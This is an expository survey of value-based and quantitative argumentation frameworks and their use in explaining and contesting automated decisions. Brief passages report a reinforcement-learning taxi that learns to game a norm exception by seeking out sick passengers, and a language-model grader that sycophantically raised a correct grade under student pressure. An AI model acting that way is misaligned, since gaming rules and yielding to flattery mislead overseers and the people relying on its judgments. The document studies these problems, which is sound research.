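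### Disputing whether the action promotes the value

A critic may ask whether cameras promote life, but a VAF cannot represent a debate about the answer, because the function val assigns each argument its value. Verheij (2013) proposes modelling such debates in DefLog, a logical language he had developed before writing *Arguments About Values*. In DefLog, a → p means that a supports p, and a → ×p means that a attacks p. These sentences can be nested, so a person can support or attack the link between two claims as well as the claims themselves.

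Promoting a value is then a kind of support, and demoting it is a kind of attack. Let c stand for installing the cameras and f for freedom. The civil liberties objection is c → ×f. The government might reply that the cameras photograph only cars that are speeding, and that nobody has a right to speed unobserved. If r stands for this reply, the government's position is r → ×(c → ×f). The government is denying that the cameras demote freedom at all, rather than admitting the loss and ranking life higher. An opponent can see that they need to answer r, and that explaining why freedom matters would be wasted effort.

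Verheij gives the example of the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A believer in free markets could say that the deduction demotes a free housing market because it inflates prices. The VVD is the Dutch party one would expect to agree, but it defended the deduction for years. A key reason seems to have been that the deduction kept taxes down for high earners. The policy therefore affects two values, but a VAF would allow its argument only one.

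His model of the VVD's reply seems less successful because it treats the preference for low taxes as an attack on the claim that the deduction demotes a free market. A person can prefer low taxes and still admit that the deduction distorts the market, so the model merges two replies that an opponent needs to tell apart. Verheij expects that someone could prove an exact correspondence between his translation and VAFs, but he doesn't prove it.

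### Disputing the value order

A VAF takes the audience's ranking of values as given. Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* makes the ranking part of the debate by turning each preference into an argument. Its extended framework, (Args, R, D), adds a set D of attacks on attacks to Dung's arguments (Args) and attacks (R). An argument A defeats B relative to a set S of accepted arguments if A attacks B and no argument in S attacks that attack.

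In the camera dispute, "life matters more than freedom" would be an argument of this new kind. It attacks only the arrow from the freedom objection to the case for cameras, not the objection itself. This argument and its opposite, "freedom matters more than life", attack each other. A further argument about whose ranking applies decides between them.

An opponent can then attack the ranking directly. For example, a civil liberties group could say that a government that always put life above freedom would have to ban motorcycles. To reply, the government would have to do more than repeat its ranking.

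Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate the idea with two weather forecasts. One speaker cites the BBC's forecast of sun, and the other cites CNN's forecast of rain. The first says that the BBC is more trustworthy. The second says that CNN is statistically more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. Nobody answers that last point, so the forecast of rain wins. A ranking of values can be supported in the same way.

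These frameworks can be rewritten as ordinary argument graphs. An attack from A to B becomes a chain in which A attacks "not A", "not A" attacks "A defeats B", and "A defeats B" attacks B. The preference argument also attacks "A defeats B". Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that the original arguments keep the same status, as long as preferences and audiences form separate levels above the arguments they affect. Four values require 12 preference arguments and ten require 90, which is manageable, but a graph with a separate argument for every possible audience soon becomes impractical because the number of possible value rankings grows much faster.

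The rewriting also means that players no longer have to rank values unnecessarily, as they sometimes did in earlier dialogue games. Suppose argument X rests on the value of life, and arguments Y and Z rest on freedom. Y attacks X, Z attacks Y, and X attacks Z. If life ranks first, Y's attack on X fails. If freedom ranks first, X's attack on Z fails, so Z defeats Y. X survives either way, but the earlier games still made its defender commit to a ranking. In the new game, the defender can try "life first", hear the opponent answer "freedom first", then withdraw the claim and use Z against Y instead. Having committed to "freedom first", the opponent can't use X's attack on Z. An agent therefore has to reveal only the preferences its argument depends on.

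### Values that decide what an agent argues from

In all of this work, values come in after somebody has made an argument. Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, call the relationship between an argument and its value "opaque" in such models. They observe that people with access to the same information argue from different parts of it, and that their values affect which parts they choose.

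In Zurek and Wyner's value-based reasoning framework, each agent sets a threshold for each value and rates each proposition on each value. The agent will argue from a proposition only if the proposition's rating reaches the threshold on every value to which the agent isn't indifferent. For example, someone who cares a lot about the taste of coffee rejects a cup that another person would drink. Zurek and Wyner admit that the test is very strict, since a high rating on one value can't make up for a low rating on another.

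Two officials might make the same argument, that drivers speed on a certain road and a camera should therefore go there. Both rate the camera proposal 3 on life and 3 on compliance. One official has a threshold of 3 for life and 0 for compliance, and the other has the reverse. If an opponent persuades both that cameras save few lives, and each lowers the rating on life to 1, the first official drops the proposal and the second keeps it.

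In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek connect this filter to ASPIC+, a method of building arguments from premises and rules. When a proposition fails an agent's test, the agent loses it as a premise and gains its negation. The agent also loses any rule that uses the proposition and allows exceptions, but keeps its axioms and the rules that hold without exception. For example, an official who cares strongly about privacy might come to deny that the state may photograph drivers, which undermines any argument with that proposition as a premise.

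It may also mislead an opponent, because it looks like a disagreement about what is true or permitted. Wallner and colleagues give the example of an argument for killing half of humanity to prevent overpopulation. A person could accept that its parts are true and still refuse to use it. Evidence won't change such a refusal, so an opponent needs to know whether the agent rejects a premise as false or as unacceptable.

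They also show how agents can agree without sharing reasons. In their example, adapted here to the cameras, two councillors accept that a camera should go on Mill Road. Someone objects that the road needs no changes. One councillor answers that people have died there, and the other that drivers there flout the law. Neither will use the other's answer. A joint statement containing only what both accept would therefore recommend the camera but not answer the objection. In formal terms, the set of arguments that all agents accept is conflict-free but may not be admissible.

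In this framework the thresholds and ratings are private, and an opponent can't work them out from the arguments alone. In a VAF, by contrast, a complete list of what an agent accepts can reveal much of its value order. If people choose their premises as this framework describes, disclosure matters more than the VAF results suggest.

### A sprinkler and its objectors

The frameworks so far say little about how a value connects to anything a machine can measure. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *CAVA*, supply that connection and illustrate it with an automatic garden sprinkler. Their model has several layers:

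- Features are things the system can observe. Here they are whether the garden is watered and how much water the system uses.
- Influences connect features to values. The state of the garden influences "functioning", and water use influences "conservation". Both values lead to a "root value", where the chain stops.
- Perspectives are preferences. For functioning, a watered garden is better than a dry one. For conservation, using no water is better than using some. At the root, functioning ranks above conservation.
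- Contexts are conditions that change the rest of the model when they hold.

An argument consists of an option, a feature and the chain of values from that feature to the root. In dry weather, the only acceptable argument is for turning the sprinkler on, because that waters the garden and so serves functioning. Rain creates a new context, in which the garden gets watered whether or not the sprinkler runs, and functioning no longer ranks above conservation. Leaving the sprinkler off then satisfies both values, while turning it on satisfies only functioning, so the system leaves it off.

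Someone who disagrees with the sprinkler can challenge any layer. The results below come from applying McKinlay and colleagues' definitions to some possible objections.

| What the objector challenges | Objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome for a feature | This rain is too light to water the garden | Each option serves one value, and neither is best |
| An influence | The tank holds free rainwater, so using it wastes nothing | In rain, the two options tie |
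| A preference between states of a feature | This is a cactus bed, which should stay dry | The sprinkler stays off in dry weather |
| A preference between values | There is a drought, so conservation comes first | The sprinkler stays off in dry weather |
| A context | Rain is no reason to stop putting functioning first | In rain, the two options tie |

The last result is odd, because even someone who puts functioning first would presumably prefer not to waste water if the garden gets watered either way. But when functioning is ranked above conservation, the argument from functioning defeats the argument from conservation, and nothing is left to break the tie. The rain context avoids this only by removing the ranking. An objector who had seen only the two rankings might think the designers had changed their minds about what matters, when they may only have been working around this feature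 of the rules.

Contexts can also conflict. One context overrides another if it is more specific, meaning that its conditions include all of the other's and at least one more. But suppose one context puts conservation first in a drought and another puts functioning first when the lawn is newly sown. Both could apply in a dry spring, and neither is more specific. The framework doesn't define a combined model for that case, so an objector could point out that the sprinkler has no declared order for the two values.

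Unlike Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme, CAVA has no goals. McKinlay and colleagues say the link between the two approaches needs more study. They have not yet implemented CAVA in software, and they note that it favors options that serve the values as fully as possible, although people often settle for one that is good enough.

### What the precision costs

Even the small models in these papers take work to build. The camera model has only three propositions about the world, which allow eight states, and ten would allow 1,024. To build it, researchers drew on responses that road safety organizations, motoring lobbies and civil liberties groups submitted to a government consultation.

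Whoever builds the model decides which objections can be raised within it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the choice of values as part of setting up the problem, so someone who thinks the cameras are unfair to poorer drivers must first get fairness added to the list of values. Their critical questions let an opponent dispute what the model contains, but Parmenides leaves out the questions about the model's components.

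There is little evidence about how well any of this works outside the examples. In the 57 articles that Morgan and Wyner reviewed, generalizability was the most common limitation after complexity. Some authors designed their framework for a single application. Others designed theirs in the abstract and left claims about its usability for later testing, perhaps for lack of realistic scenarios or data. A typical test case is a puzzle about a farmer who must take a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. Morgan and Wyner suggest that researchers build realistic dilemmas and data sets to compare their proposals. Wyner co-developed the value-based reasoning framework, so the criticism applies to some of his own work.

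Only 16 of the 57 articles discuss dialogue between parties, so most of this research involves no opponent. The review also found that authors often use "value" without defining it, and that it is sometimes unclear whether an agent has goals or just follows its values from one step to the next. That is awkward for a scheme whose main improvement is to separate the goal from the value. The trials of Parmenides come closer to real disputes, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson's account describes what the system collects and doesn't compare the objections with those people would have made in a letter or petition.

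Some of the gain in precision doesn't require a model. A government could state the circumstances, the action, the expected result, the goal and the value in five sentences. A motorist could then see that the case for cameras depends on drivers slowing down. Only the full graph showed that attacking this assumption would leave the cameras in place, and that the motorist should instead dispute the effect on deaths.

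## Explanations taken from the principle that chose the action

The government's five sentences help the motorist only if they give its actual reasons for choosing the cameras. If it wanted the fines, the motorist could refute the claim about deaths and the government could still install the cameras. Software can produce the same mismatch without anyone intending to deceive, when one program picks the action, another writes a plausible justification, and nothing ensures that the justification matches the reasons for the choice.

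A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, which helps an opponent work out what would follow from denying a claim. Rebutting an unfaithful explanation can still have an effect, because an institution that has promised to act on defensible reasons may have to reconsider once somebody refutes the reason it gave, whatever its real motive. But the opponent can't predict what it will decide next. For systems that follow explicit rules, researchers can build the explanation from the same parts that make the decision. Whether a language model's stated values drive its output is a separate question.

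### A robot that scores its duties

The most detailed example is a robot that looks after an elderly patient. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage the patient if they have been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a waiting position. The robot could already rank these actions ethically but couldn't explain the ranking. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) turns the ranking into arguments.

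The agent chooses an action in three steps. First, sensors and other inputs determine ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. Then a decision tree, which a program derived from an ethicist's examples, scores each action on seven duties. Finally, a principle sorts the actions. A score of 1 means that the action somewhat satisfies a duty, and 2 means that it greatly satisfies it. Scores of −1 and −2 mean that the action violates the duty to the same degrees. The duties, in the order of the scores, are to honor commitments, maintain readiness, minimize harm to the patient, maximize good to the patient, minimize non-interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility.

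The principle consists of ten alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference in score for each of the seven duties. The robot ranks action a above action b if the difference in their scores, v(a) − v(b), meets every minimum in at least one clause u. A negative minimum allows a to do worse than b on that duty by up to that amount. If one clause ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, the principle favors neither.

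Ethicists supplied the principle indirectly, by judging pairs of actions in cases where they agreed on the answer. A learning program started with every minimum as low as possible, then raised some of them until no wrongly ordered pair satisfied any clause, while every correctly ordered pair still satisfied at least one.

Suppose the robot has reminded the patient to take her medication, she has refused, and the battery is full. "Warn" scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0) and "charge" scores (0, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Clause 7 decides between them:

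| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn minus charge | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimum in clause 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Under clause 7, an action ranks above another if it is at least one point better on harm, at most one point worse on commitments, at most two points worse on good, and no worse on immobility. The clause ignores readiness, non-interaction and autonomy, because their minimum difference is −4 and no action can be more than 4 points worse on any duty. The differences between warning and charging all meet their minimums, so warning ranks above charging.

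No value order could replace this principle, because whether good to the patient outweighs readiness depends on how much of each is at stake. Under clause 4, one extra point of good to the patient outweighs a loss of up to three points of readiness, if no other duty suffers. Under clause 9, three extra points of readiness outweigh a loss of up to two points of good.

Liao and colleagues then translate the rankings into an argument graph. The argument for charging assumes that the scores for charging are acceptable. Another argument uses the scores for warning and clause 7 as premises to conclude that they are not, so it attacks the first. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty in this situation, so they get no argument. The graph has ten arguments, one for each of the other four actions and six that reject one action in favor of another. No argument attacks the one for warning. The only preferred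 extension contains the argument for warning and the three that reject charging, notifying and returning in favor of warning.

The translation came after the robot, so it could have been just another plausible explanation of the robot's behavior. Liao and colleagues offer a proof that the graph always accepts the actions that the robot's own sorting ranks first, so they can read the explanation off the graph. The robot warned the patient because a degree-1 reduction in harm overrides degree-1 violations of good and autonomy. It did not charge because clause 7 and the scores for warning rule out charging. Warning and charging both score −1 on good, so the duty of good does not affect the comparison.

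### Scores, clauses and training cases

Suppose the patient wants to be left alone and asks why the robot doesn't go and charge. The explanation lets her dispute a score, the clause, or the cases from which the program learned that clause. With the paper's numbers, these objections turn out differently.

She might say that the warning greatly violates her autonomy, so it should score −2. This doesn't strengthen the case for charging, because clause 7 ignores autonomy. But it removes the only difference between warning her and notifying the overseer, which already scores −2 on autonomy, so the principle no longer prefers the warning. Or she might say that a warning won't get her to take the medication, so it should score −1 on harm, as charging does. If she wins only that point, the robot notifies the overseer. The robot returns to its waiting position only if she also shows that notifying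 would be equally useless.

She could also dispute the facts behind the scores. In a second example from Liao and colleagues, the sensors report that the battery is full, low and abnormal. A small graph about the facts resolves the conflict. A "full" reading counts against a "low" one only if the battery is normal, so the robot accepts that the battery is low. The readiness score for charging rises from 1 to 2, but the robot still warns the patient, because clause 7 doesn't depend on readiness either.

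Suppose she persuades the designers to delete clause 7 itself. Charging still loses, because clause 10 also ranks warning above it. Clause 10 requires a gain of at least one point on harm and allows a loss of one point on each of commitments, good and immobility. The published explanation for rejecting charging cites clause 7 but doesn't mention clause 10. It is faithful, but it would lead her to expect that defeating clause 7 would reverse the rejection. A faithful explanation can therefore mislead an opponent when it omits a second sufficient reason for the decision.

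Only clause 7 ranks warning above returning to the waiting position, so deleting it would help her in one way, by leaving neither action ranked above the other. An explanation of why the robot didn't return to its position would have been more useful to her than one of why it didn't charge.

She can't make this objection inside the graph. Liao and colleagues say that an opponent could attack clauses as well as scores, but for simplicity their graph only allows attacks on the acceptability of the scores, and these have to come from the scores of a better action. An objection that a score is wrong has to go to the people who maintain the decision tree.

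An opponent could probably object most effectively to the training cases, but the explanation leaves them out. The program learned clause 7 from ethicists' judgments about particular pairs of actions, and a clause can also cover pairs that no ethicist considered. The patient might reasonably ask whether any of the training cases involved a competent adult who had refused a minor medicine. A lawyer can argue that an unwelcome precedent had different facts, but to argue the same way, the patient would need to know which cases set the minimum of 1 on harm. Liao and colleagues leave representing the link between the principle and its cases to future work. They also expect that systems able to argue for their actions will earn more trust, but they don't test this with patients.

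### One set of arguments for deciding and explaining

Liao and colleagues added arguments to a robot that decided without them, whereas *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) proposes a system that would choose its action by formal argumentation under moral principles. The same arguments would also explain the action.

Their example is a hospital robot that serves three patients in separate rooms and has to return to a charging station before its battery runs out. A patient's request doesn't specify whether the task is to fetch water or to resuscitate somebody, because patients could otherwise exaggerate to get served sooner. The robot has only probabilities for each kind of task. An ordinary decision procedure would give every outcome a utility and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

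Suppose the robot can resuscitate the patient in front of it, but could not then reach the charger. If each rescue is worth 100 and two other patients will each need one later with a probability of 0.9, charging has an expected utility of 180 and the rescue has 100, so the robot leaves the patient and goes to charge. Baum and colleagues say that some ethicists would think this wrong, and that even those who disagree should see that nobody would trust such a robot. They conclude that designers should constrain it with explicit principles ranked by priority.

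Such principles would also change what a relative of the abandoned patient could dispute. To challenge the expected-utility calculation, the relative would have to find a mistaken probability or utility, and a small correction wouldn't reverse a result of 180 to 100. With a principle, the relative could object to its content, its place in the order, or how the robot applied it.

Baum and colleagues define principles in terms of the actual state of the world, regardless of what the robot knows. If the robot ignores a request that was probably for water and the patient turns out to have needed resuscitation, it has violated a principle even though its estimate was reasonable. Its explanation would therefore need to include the probabilities it used, so that the relative could tell a bad principle from a good one applied to incomplete information.

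### Whose norm prevailed

The care robot has one principle, which one group of ethicists shaped. Many machines answer to several parties with different norms. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, design a moral adviser that represents each party separately, and name it after Pinocchio's companion. In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on whether to call the police:

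- A (parents): The teenager has behaved badly, so the home should alert the parents, and once it has done so it should not call the police.
- B (law): A minor who smokes marijuana acts illegally, so the home should call the police.
- C (manufacturer): The company should do good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D (teenager): If the marijuana is for medical use, the norm that makes it illegal doesn't apply.
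- E (observation): The marijuana is for recreation.

A and C each conflict with B, D undercuts B, and E defeats D. The graph has two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, so the system needs values to choose between them. B promotes legality and health. A and C together promote health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and the good of consumers. The example ranks legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health.

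The system compares the two sets of values by checking whether, for each value in one set, the other contains a value at least as important. Legality is more important than every value that A and C promote, so the home calls the police. Its explanation gives the two legal norms from which B follows, the reason for choosing {B, E}, and how each rival argument was defeated. The parents and the manufacturer can see that B defeated their arguments, and the teenager can see that the observation defeated D.

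The explanation must include the reason for choosing {B, E}. The home rejects A because it accepts B, but it could equally have rejected B because it accepted A, so telling the parents only that B defeated A wouldn't explain the choice. Once they know the ranking, they can see that putting responsibility above legality would reverse the decision. They could also object to the method of comparison. Under another method in the paper, which compares the sets by their least important values, the two sets tie because both include health. The teenager can challenge the decision more easily by showing that the use is medical. Then E fails, D defeats B, and the home doesn't call the police under any ranking.

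*The Jiminy Advisor*, a later and fuller version by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, drops the single ranking because the parties may never agree on one. The system looks for agreement in four stages. It considers each party's arguments separately, then puts them all into one graph. If the conflict remains, it combines the parties' norms, which can produce arguments that no party could have made alone. As a last resort, it applies its own rules about which party takes priority in the circumstances.

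They also describe how such a system could explain an obligation in a dialogue, using the example of a smart speaker. The speaker detects signs of a serious danger to society and reports them to the authorities. If a user asks why, it can answer that one of the norms supplied on behalf of users requires devices to report such dangers. If she objects that another of these norms protects her privacy, the speaker can reply that an argument for complying with the law defeats the privacy argument. If she asks why the law comes first, it can cite the adviser's rule that the law takes priority over users when there is such a danger.

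The exchange shows the user that the norm requiring the report came from the users' side. She might otherwise have blamed the law, but its argument only removed the privacy norm that conflicted with reporting. She can also see what to dispute. Another of the adviser's rules gives users priority over the law when there is no such danger, so if she shows that there was none, the speaker has nothing to report and protects her privacy.

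Liao and colleagues point to existing dialogue games for exchanges like this one but don't test them on users. They also take the adviser's priority rules as given. A user who thinks the law should not come first, even in an emergency, can find the rule but no argument for it that she could answer. The parties must also foresee the morally sensitive situations, because the system can apply only the norms they supplied.

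### Questioning a system that gives no reasons

All these explanations depend on access to norms or scores. If a system is opaque and has learned from data, an opponent may see only its inputs and outputs. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) proposes an investigator agent that questions such a system about its compliance with an ethical policy. The test case is a film recommender, and the policy requires its recommendations to span at least ten genres when a user enters an independent action film by a female director. Few such films appear in the data, so the recommender might give poor recommendations to people who like them.

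A recommender can't hold a conversation, so a program called the suspect agent wraps it. The investigator opens a topic, such as films by female directors. The suspect runs the recommender on films of that kind and reports each result as an argument, which consists of an input and a description of the output's variety as high, medium or low. Two arguments attack each other if they have the same user and similar films but different descriptions. The investigator then computes which arguments can be accepted together.

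In a small trial, the suspect, a recommender, gave ten answers about films by female directors. Three conflicted with none of the others. Conflicts among the other seven left four maximal sets of compatible answers. One answer that reported high variety belonged to only one of the four sets, because it conflicted with answers about four similar films. The recommender did not behave consistently for that user and that kind of film.

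Answers alone can prove a breach, without any knowledge of how the recommender works. If one independent action film by a female director produces recommendations from only four genres, the recommender has broken the policy. The suspect can't give a flattering account of itself, since its answers come from running the recommender. The conflicts also show where a small change in the input changes the result, which is a good place to look for further breaches.

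Answers alone can't show whether the recommender complies with the policy for films the investigator hasn't tried, or why it chose what it did. Two recommenders could give the same answers even if one relied on the director's sex and the other on plot keywords. An opponent could prove that either one broke the policy but couldn't say which part of its reasoning was wrong. Aler Tubella and colleagues add that their approach fails when an investigator can't construct suitable inputs or describe the outputs in the policy's terms.

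Their formal test for compliance also needs fixing. It accepts a topic only if every description in it appears among the accepted answers. In the film example, the topic contains high, medium and low variety, so a recommender that always gave high variety would fail. They intend others to adapt the test. Until someone does, an opponent would do better to rely on the individual answers than on the test's overall result.

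### Advisers for an agent that learns

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, creates a similar difficulty. Designers can penalize the agent for breaking a norm, but this does not guarantee what it learns. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, combines such an agent with Jiminy-style advisers. In the resulting system, π-NoCCHIO, an argumentation engine determines whether a norm applies in the current context, and the agent learns to pursue its task under that supervision. The test environments include simulated taxis, and one of the norms forbids speeding.

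The advisers' graph can explain why the ban on speeding applied at a given moment, and an opponent can attack that explanation, as in the smart home case. But the graph can't explain why the agent took one lawful route rather than another, because the agent learned how to drive from rewards.

Alcaraz admits that the system needs norms in an explicit, structured form, which people often have to write by hand. Listing the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that restore it, is even harder. He says this could drastically limit where people can use the approach. His remedy is an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind the advisers' decisions and the conflicts between them. An opponent could then question again whether the explanations are faithful, because the extracted arguments might not match the norms a party actually holds.

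The other problem he identifies is norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game a norm instead of following it, much as learning agents exploit flaws in their rewards. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed only when carrying a sick passenger might learn to seek out sick passengers. The advisers' explanation of any one trip would be correct, since the exception did apply. An opponent who examined only that trip would find nothing to rebut. To find the problem, they would have to look at how the taxi came to have so many sick passengers. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance during training.

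## Contesting a decision by changing its argument graph

The patient in the care-robot example could work out which score to dispute, but she couldn't change it herself. Some researchers think an opponent mainly needs the power to change a decision, whether or not anyone has named the values behind it. A system is contestable if an affected party can challenge its decisions and change them when the challenge is sound.

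Leofante and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that contestable AI needs computational argumentation. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as classifying contestable systems by what people contest, who contests it, and how. The patient, a nurse or a relative might contest one score or the whole decision by correcting a fact, changing a number or adding an argument. Argumentation suits this because one graph can explain the decision, represent the conflict and take in the objection. The system can then recalculate without the two sides having to agree on a list of values.

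### Starting strengths and the DF-QuAD rule

Most of this work uses quantitative argument graphs, which extend Dung's by letting arrows represent support as well as attack and by giving every argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. An argument's final strength is its starting strength, lowered by its attackers and raised by its supporters.

A standard rule for the calculation is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". For an argument with starting strength v₀, it works as follows:

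1. Combine the final strengths of the attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). If there are no attackers, a = 0.
2. Combine the supporters in the same way into s.
3. If a is at least as large as s, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(a − s). Otherwise it is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a).

The calculation begins with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, and ends with the decision.

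Suppose a council's software evaluates a proposal to put a speed camera on Mill Road, and gives the proposal a starting strength of 0.5. One argument, that the camera would intrude on drivers' privacy, attacks the proposal with a strength of 0.8 and lowers it to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. A resident who wants the camera replies that it photographs only speeding cars. If her reply has a strength of 0.75, it lowers the privacy argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2, and the proposal rises to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

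If the council acts only on scores above 0.5, she has still lost. Even removing the privacy argument would only bring the proposal back to 0.5, so she also needs an argument in its favor. A supporting argument of strength 0.4 would now be enough, since 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.6. Without her reply about speeding cars, she would have needed one stronger than 0.8.

### Who supplies the arguments

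In 2025, Freedman and colleagues proposed "argumentative language models", in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a starting strength. A fixed rule, usually DF-QuAD, then calculates the claim's final strength. A user who disagrees can change a starting strength or add an argument. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, point out that the design handles only yes-or-no questions and gives each argument at most one attacker and one supporter.

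The graph faithfully explains the calculation because the rule uses nothing else. It doesn't explain why the model generated those arguments or output 0.8 instead of 0.6.

A language model may abandon a correct verdict too easily when challenged, which is one reason to leave the verdict to a fixed rule. *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly graded a student's essay at level 1. The student insisted that one argument on each side of the issue deserved level 2, and the model agreed, although the rubric required more. The paper's system instead has two models debate the essay, one tending to praise it and the other to criticise it. A third model turns the debate into a Dung-style argument graph, in which arguments have no strengths. A program computes which arguments to accept, and the model then assigns a grade. If the student challenges the grade,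 the models hold another round of debate, and any new arguments are added to the graph.

In a test on 500 essays, the system's first grades were about as accurate as GPT-4's, and its grades after a challenge were significantly more accurate than those of the ordinary models. When the graph allows several positions, the system accepts the one with the most arguments. That seems a poor tie-breaker, since a student could gain an advantage by splitting one point into three.

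In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) model the reasons of both the machine and the person contesting a decision. In an argumentative exchange, each side has a private graph with private starting strengths, called biases. Each graph yields a positive, neutral or negative stance on the decision. If the stances differ, the two sides take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph, and each reassesses the decision in light of what the other has added.

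The shared graph contains arguments and arrows but no strengths. If a machine recommends a film because the acting is good, the person can dispute the acting or raise a separate objection, but can't see how much the acting counted. In simulations with artificial people, Rago and colleagues found that the strongest argument was not always the most effective. One likely reason is that an argument may start with a strength of 0.9 in the machine's graph but 0.2 in the person's. Perelman's point that a speaker has to argue from the audience's values seems to hold here, although the graph doesn't represent anyone's values.

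### Finding a change that reverses the result

An opponent who can edit a graph still has to know which edit would help. This is hard to tell in a large graph, because an argument can affect the decision by several routes, some favorable and some not.

Yin and colleagues treat this as a search problem. In their graphs, each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the strength of the argument it starts from. The user chooses a desired final strength, and an algorithm searches for arrow weights that produce it. The algorithm changes each weight slightly, measures the effect on the result, adjusts all the weights to bring the result closer to the desired strength, and repeats.

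The algorithm succeeded on every graph the researchers tried, including dense ones with up to 904 arrows. The graphs were random, and the target was always halfway between the lowest and highest strengths that any weights could produce, so a solution always existed. The researchers have not yet tested the method with users.

Their example shows how a search can fail. A recommender scores a film at 0.827, and a user thinks 0.3 would be right. The acting and the themes support the film, and the writing counts slightly against it. Giving the acting no weight lowers the score only to 0.802. Under the rule they use for this example, also removing the themes' weight and giving the writing full weight would still leave the score at about 0.78 or higher. The film's starting strength is too high for these changes to bring the score down to 0.3, so the user would have to dispute that strength instead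 of saying how little the acting matters to them.

In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) search for changes to starting strengths instead. A strength change explanation lists new starting strengths that would put the possible outcomes in a desired order. In their example, a lender approves a loan only if the argument for acceptance ends up stronger than the argument for rejection. The applicant specifies which arguments' starting strengths may change, and the best explanation has the smallest total change.

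Sometimes no such explanation exists. If none of the arguments allowed to change has a path to either outcome, changing them can't affect the order. Under the usual rules, the order also can't be reversed if the two outcomes have the same attackers and supporters and their own starting strengths are fixed.

Kampik and colleagues tested their search on random layered graphs, 100 for each of four layouts. The arguments in the first layer have no attackers or supporters, so they correspond roughly to the facts of a case, and the last layer contains the outcomes. When only the first layer could change, the search succeeded in 0 to 3 percent of the graphs. When only the middle layers could change, it succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of the graphs with three outcomes and 24 to 33 percent of those with eight. When everything could change, it succeeded in 99 to 100 percent.

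These results suggest that the right to correct the facts may be of little use if everything between the facts and the decision is fixed. They don't establish this, because real graphs aren't random and a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists. The near-perfect success rate in the last case is unsurprising. If everything can change, one can always choose the outcome directly by setting the outcomes' starting strengths in the desired order and reducing every other argument to zero.

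Both methods find changes that would produce a result, but neither checks whether those changes are justified. The resident could learn that lowering the privacy argument to 0.2 would help her, but she would still need a reason to lower it.

### Challenges that affect later decisions

When a user corrects an argumentative language model's graph, the correction applies only to that case. The next case gets a new graph, which may contain the same mistake. Dejl and colleagues' system, ArgEval, reuses its graphs. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions and builds a general graph for each. Every argument has a condition that determines when it applies. For each case, the model extracts the facts, a program deletes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. Changing an argument in a general graph can therefore affect every later case where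 that argument applies, which Dejl and colleagues call global contestability.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. Its argument graphs came from four clinical guidelines and covered nine treatments. The test used 360 invented patients, who covered every combination of selected values for age, tumor location, general fitness, a tumor marker and sex. Rules reviewed by an oncologist determined whether each treatment was suitable for each patient, which gave 3,240 reference answers.

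The researchers then contested the results for one patient, an elderly person with a tumor in the thalamus. ArgEval had ranked surgery and the higher dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. Two arguments correctly counted against the higher dose because elderly patients usually need the lower one, but four arguments for the higher dose outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the arguments' starting strengths. The surgery graph already contained the right reasons not to operate, but the language model had not applied them to the thalamus, so the researchers clarified two of the descriptions it used to extract the facts.

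After these changes, the share of correct scores across all patients rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, about 250 more correct answers. The two small corrections had a large effect, but a third of the invented patients had a tumor in the thalamus, so the surgery correction was bound to apply often. The researchers also made the changes themselves, knew the correct answers, and chose a version of ArgEval that had performed only moderately well.

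The improved version scored almost the same as the underlying language model without any graph, which scored 0.8775. The benefit was therefore that people could inspect and correct the reasoning without losing accuracy. ArgEval also used far less computation than an adapted version of Freedman and colleagues' design, which scored between 0.84 and 0.87 with the same model. But before any correction, ArgEval's accuracy with that model ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on how the researchers set it up.

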